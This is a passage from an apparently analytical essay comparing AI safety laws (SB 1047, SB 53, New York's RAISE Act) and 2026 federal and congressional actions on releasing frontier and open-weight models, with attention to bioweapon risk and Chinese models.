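| Size of catastrophe | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage for some harms | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion |
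| Names biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forbids releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Requires a shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million |

SB 53 still covers the risk of biological weapons but dropped almost everything that open developers had opposed in SB 1047. It does not make developers responsible for altered copies of their models. Developers above the compute threshold must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives someone expert-level help with a biological weapon. The plan must cover the security of unreleased weights, wording that implies a company may choose to release them.

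SB 53 also has a marginal-risk clause, which is stricter than the one in SB 1047. Information does not count towards a catastrophe if people can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer could have pointed to a smaller open model that gave the same answer under SB 1047, but SB 53 requires another kind of source, such as a website or a book. This prevents a series of slightly better open models from gradually raising the baseline against which risk is measured, which was the problem Wallace and colleagues saw in comparing each release with the last.

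Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it. Andreessen Horowitz praised some of its provisions for startups but still objected to rules on how developers build AI. SB 53 met a good deal less resistance than SB 1047 even though its central definition included the bioweapon warning, which suggests that the warning was not what made SB 1047 unacceptable to open developers.

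The success of SB 53 can't show whether the new evidence or the change in legal duties mattered more, because both came in the same year. By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had put new models under stricter biological safeguards, and Li's group had given Newsom a report to rely on.

The history of the RAISE Act suggests that the duties mattered a great deal. As first passed, the act forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would have been responsible for harm another person caused only if the harm was foreseeable and a reasonable precaution could have prevented it. This addressed the problem of intervening acts that Arnold had raised in 2023. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fine for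 a first violation to $1 million, and kept the references to weapons. The act takes effect in January 2027.

Two Democratic governors had now been offered a rule that could stop a release, and neither accepted it. Both accepted disclosure.

### Federal power over releases in 2026

The federal government did more to control releases in June 2026 than either state. President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the top AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026)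 describes this arrangement as licensing in practice.

These measures affected closed models, which a developer can take offline. A government can exercise this kind of control over an open model only before its weights are published, so the 30 days of early access matter more for open models than for closed ones.

The arrangement also lacks the jointly written standards that Seger and colleagues asked for and the thresholds set in advance that NTIA recommended. Open developers can read SB 53 and work out what they must do, but planning around a voluntary framework backed by export controls is much harder.

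### Chinese models and the next Congress

These measures do little about open-weight models from China, which led the field by the summer of 2026. Lofgren and Eshoo objected to SB 1047 because a model published elsewhere would still reach California through the internet, and that objection applies even more strongly to a model published in China. DeepSeek V3 was also trained with far less compute than the thresholds in all three state bills.

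In January 2025 Senator Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced that June, would keep federal agencies from using AI made in China and other rival countries. Such rules could protect government data and help American companies win customers, but they offer little protection against biological weapons, because an attacker can use an illegal copy as easily as a legal one. A broad import ban would also hurt researchers who study how dangerous Chinese models are, and even Amodei opposed a ban on open models.

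Hawley and Blumenthal returned to their earlier idea in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy the most advanced models unless they took part. It is the federal proposal closest to SB 1047, and it would require decisions about risky releases to be made in advance.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and that campaign groups favouring AI safety had done well while the industry's had done poorly. But Democrats were divided over SB 1047, which Wiener wrote and a Democratic legislature passed. Eight Democrats in Congress asked the Democratic governor to veto it. Any federal bill would also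 need the signature of President Trump, whose 2025 action plan left the decision to publish weights to developers.
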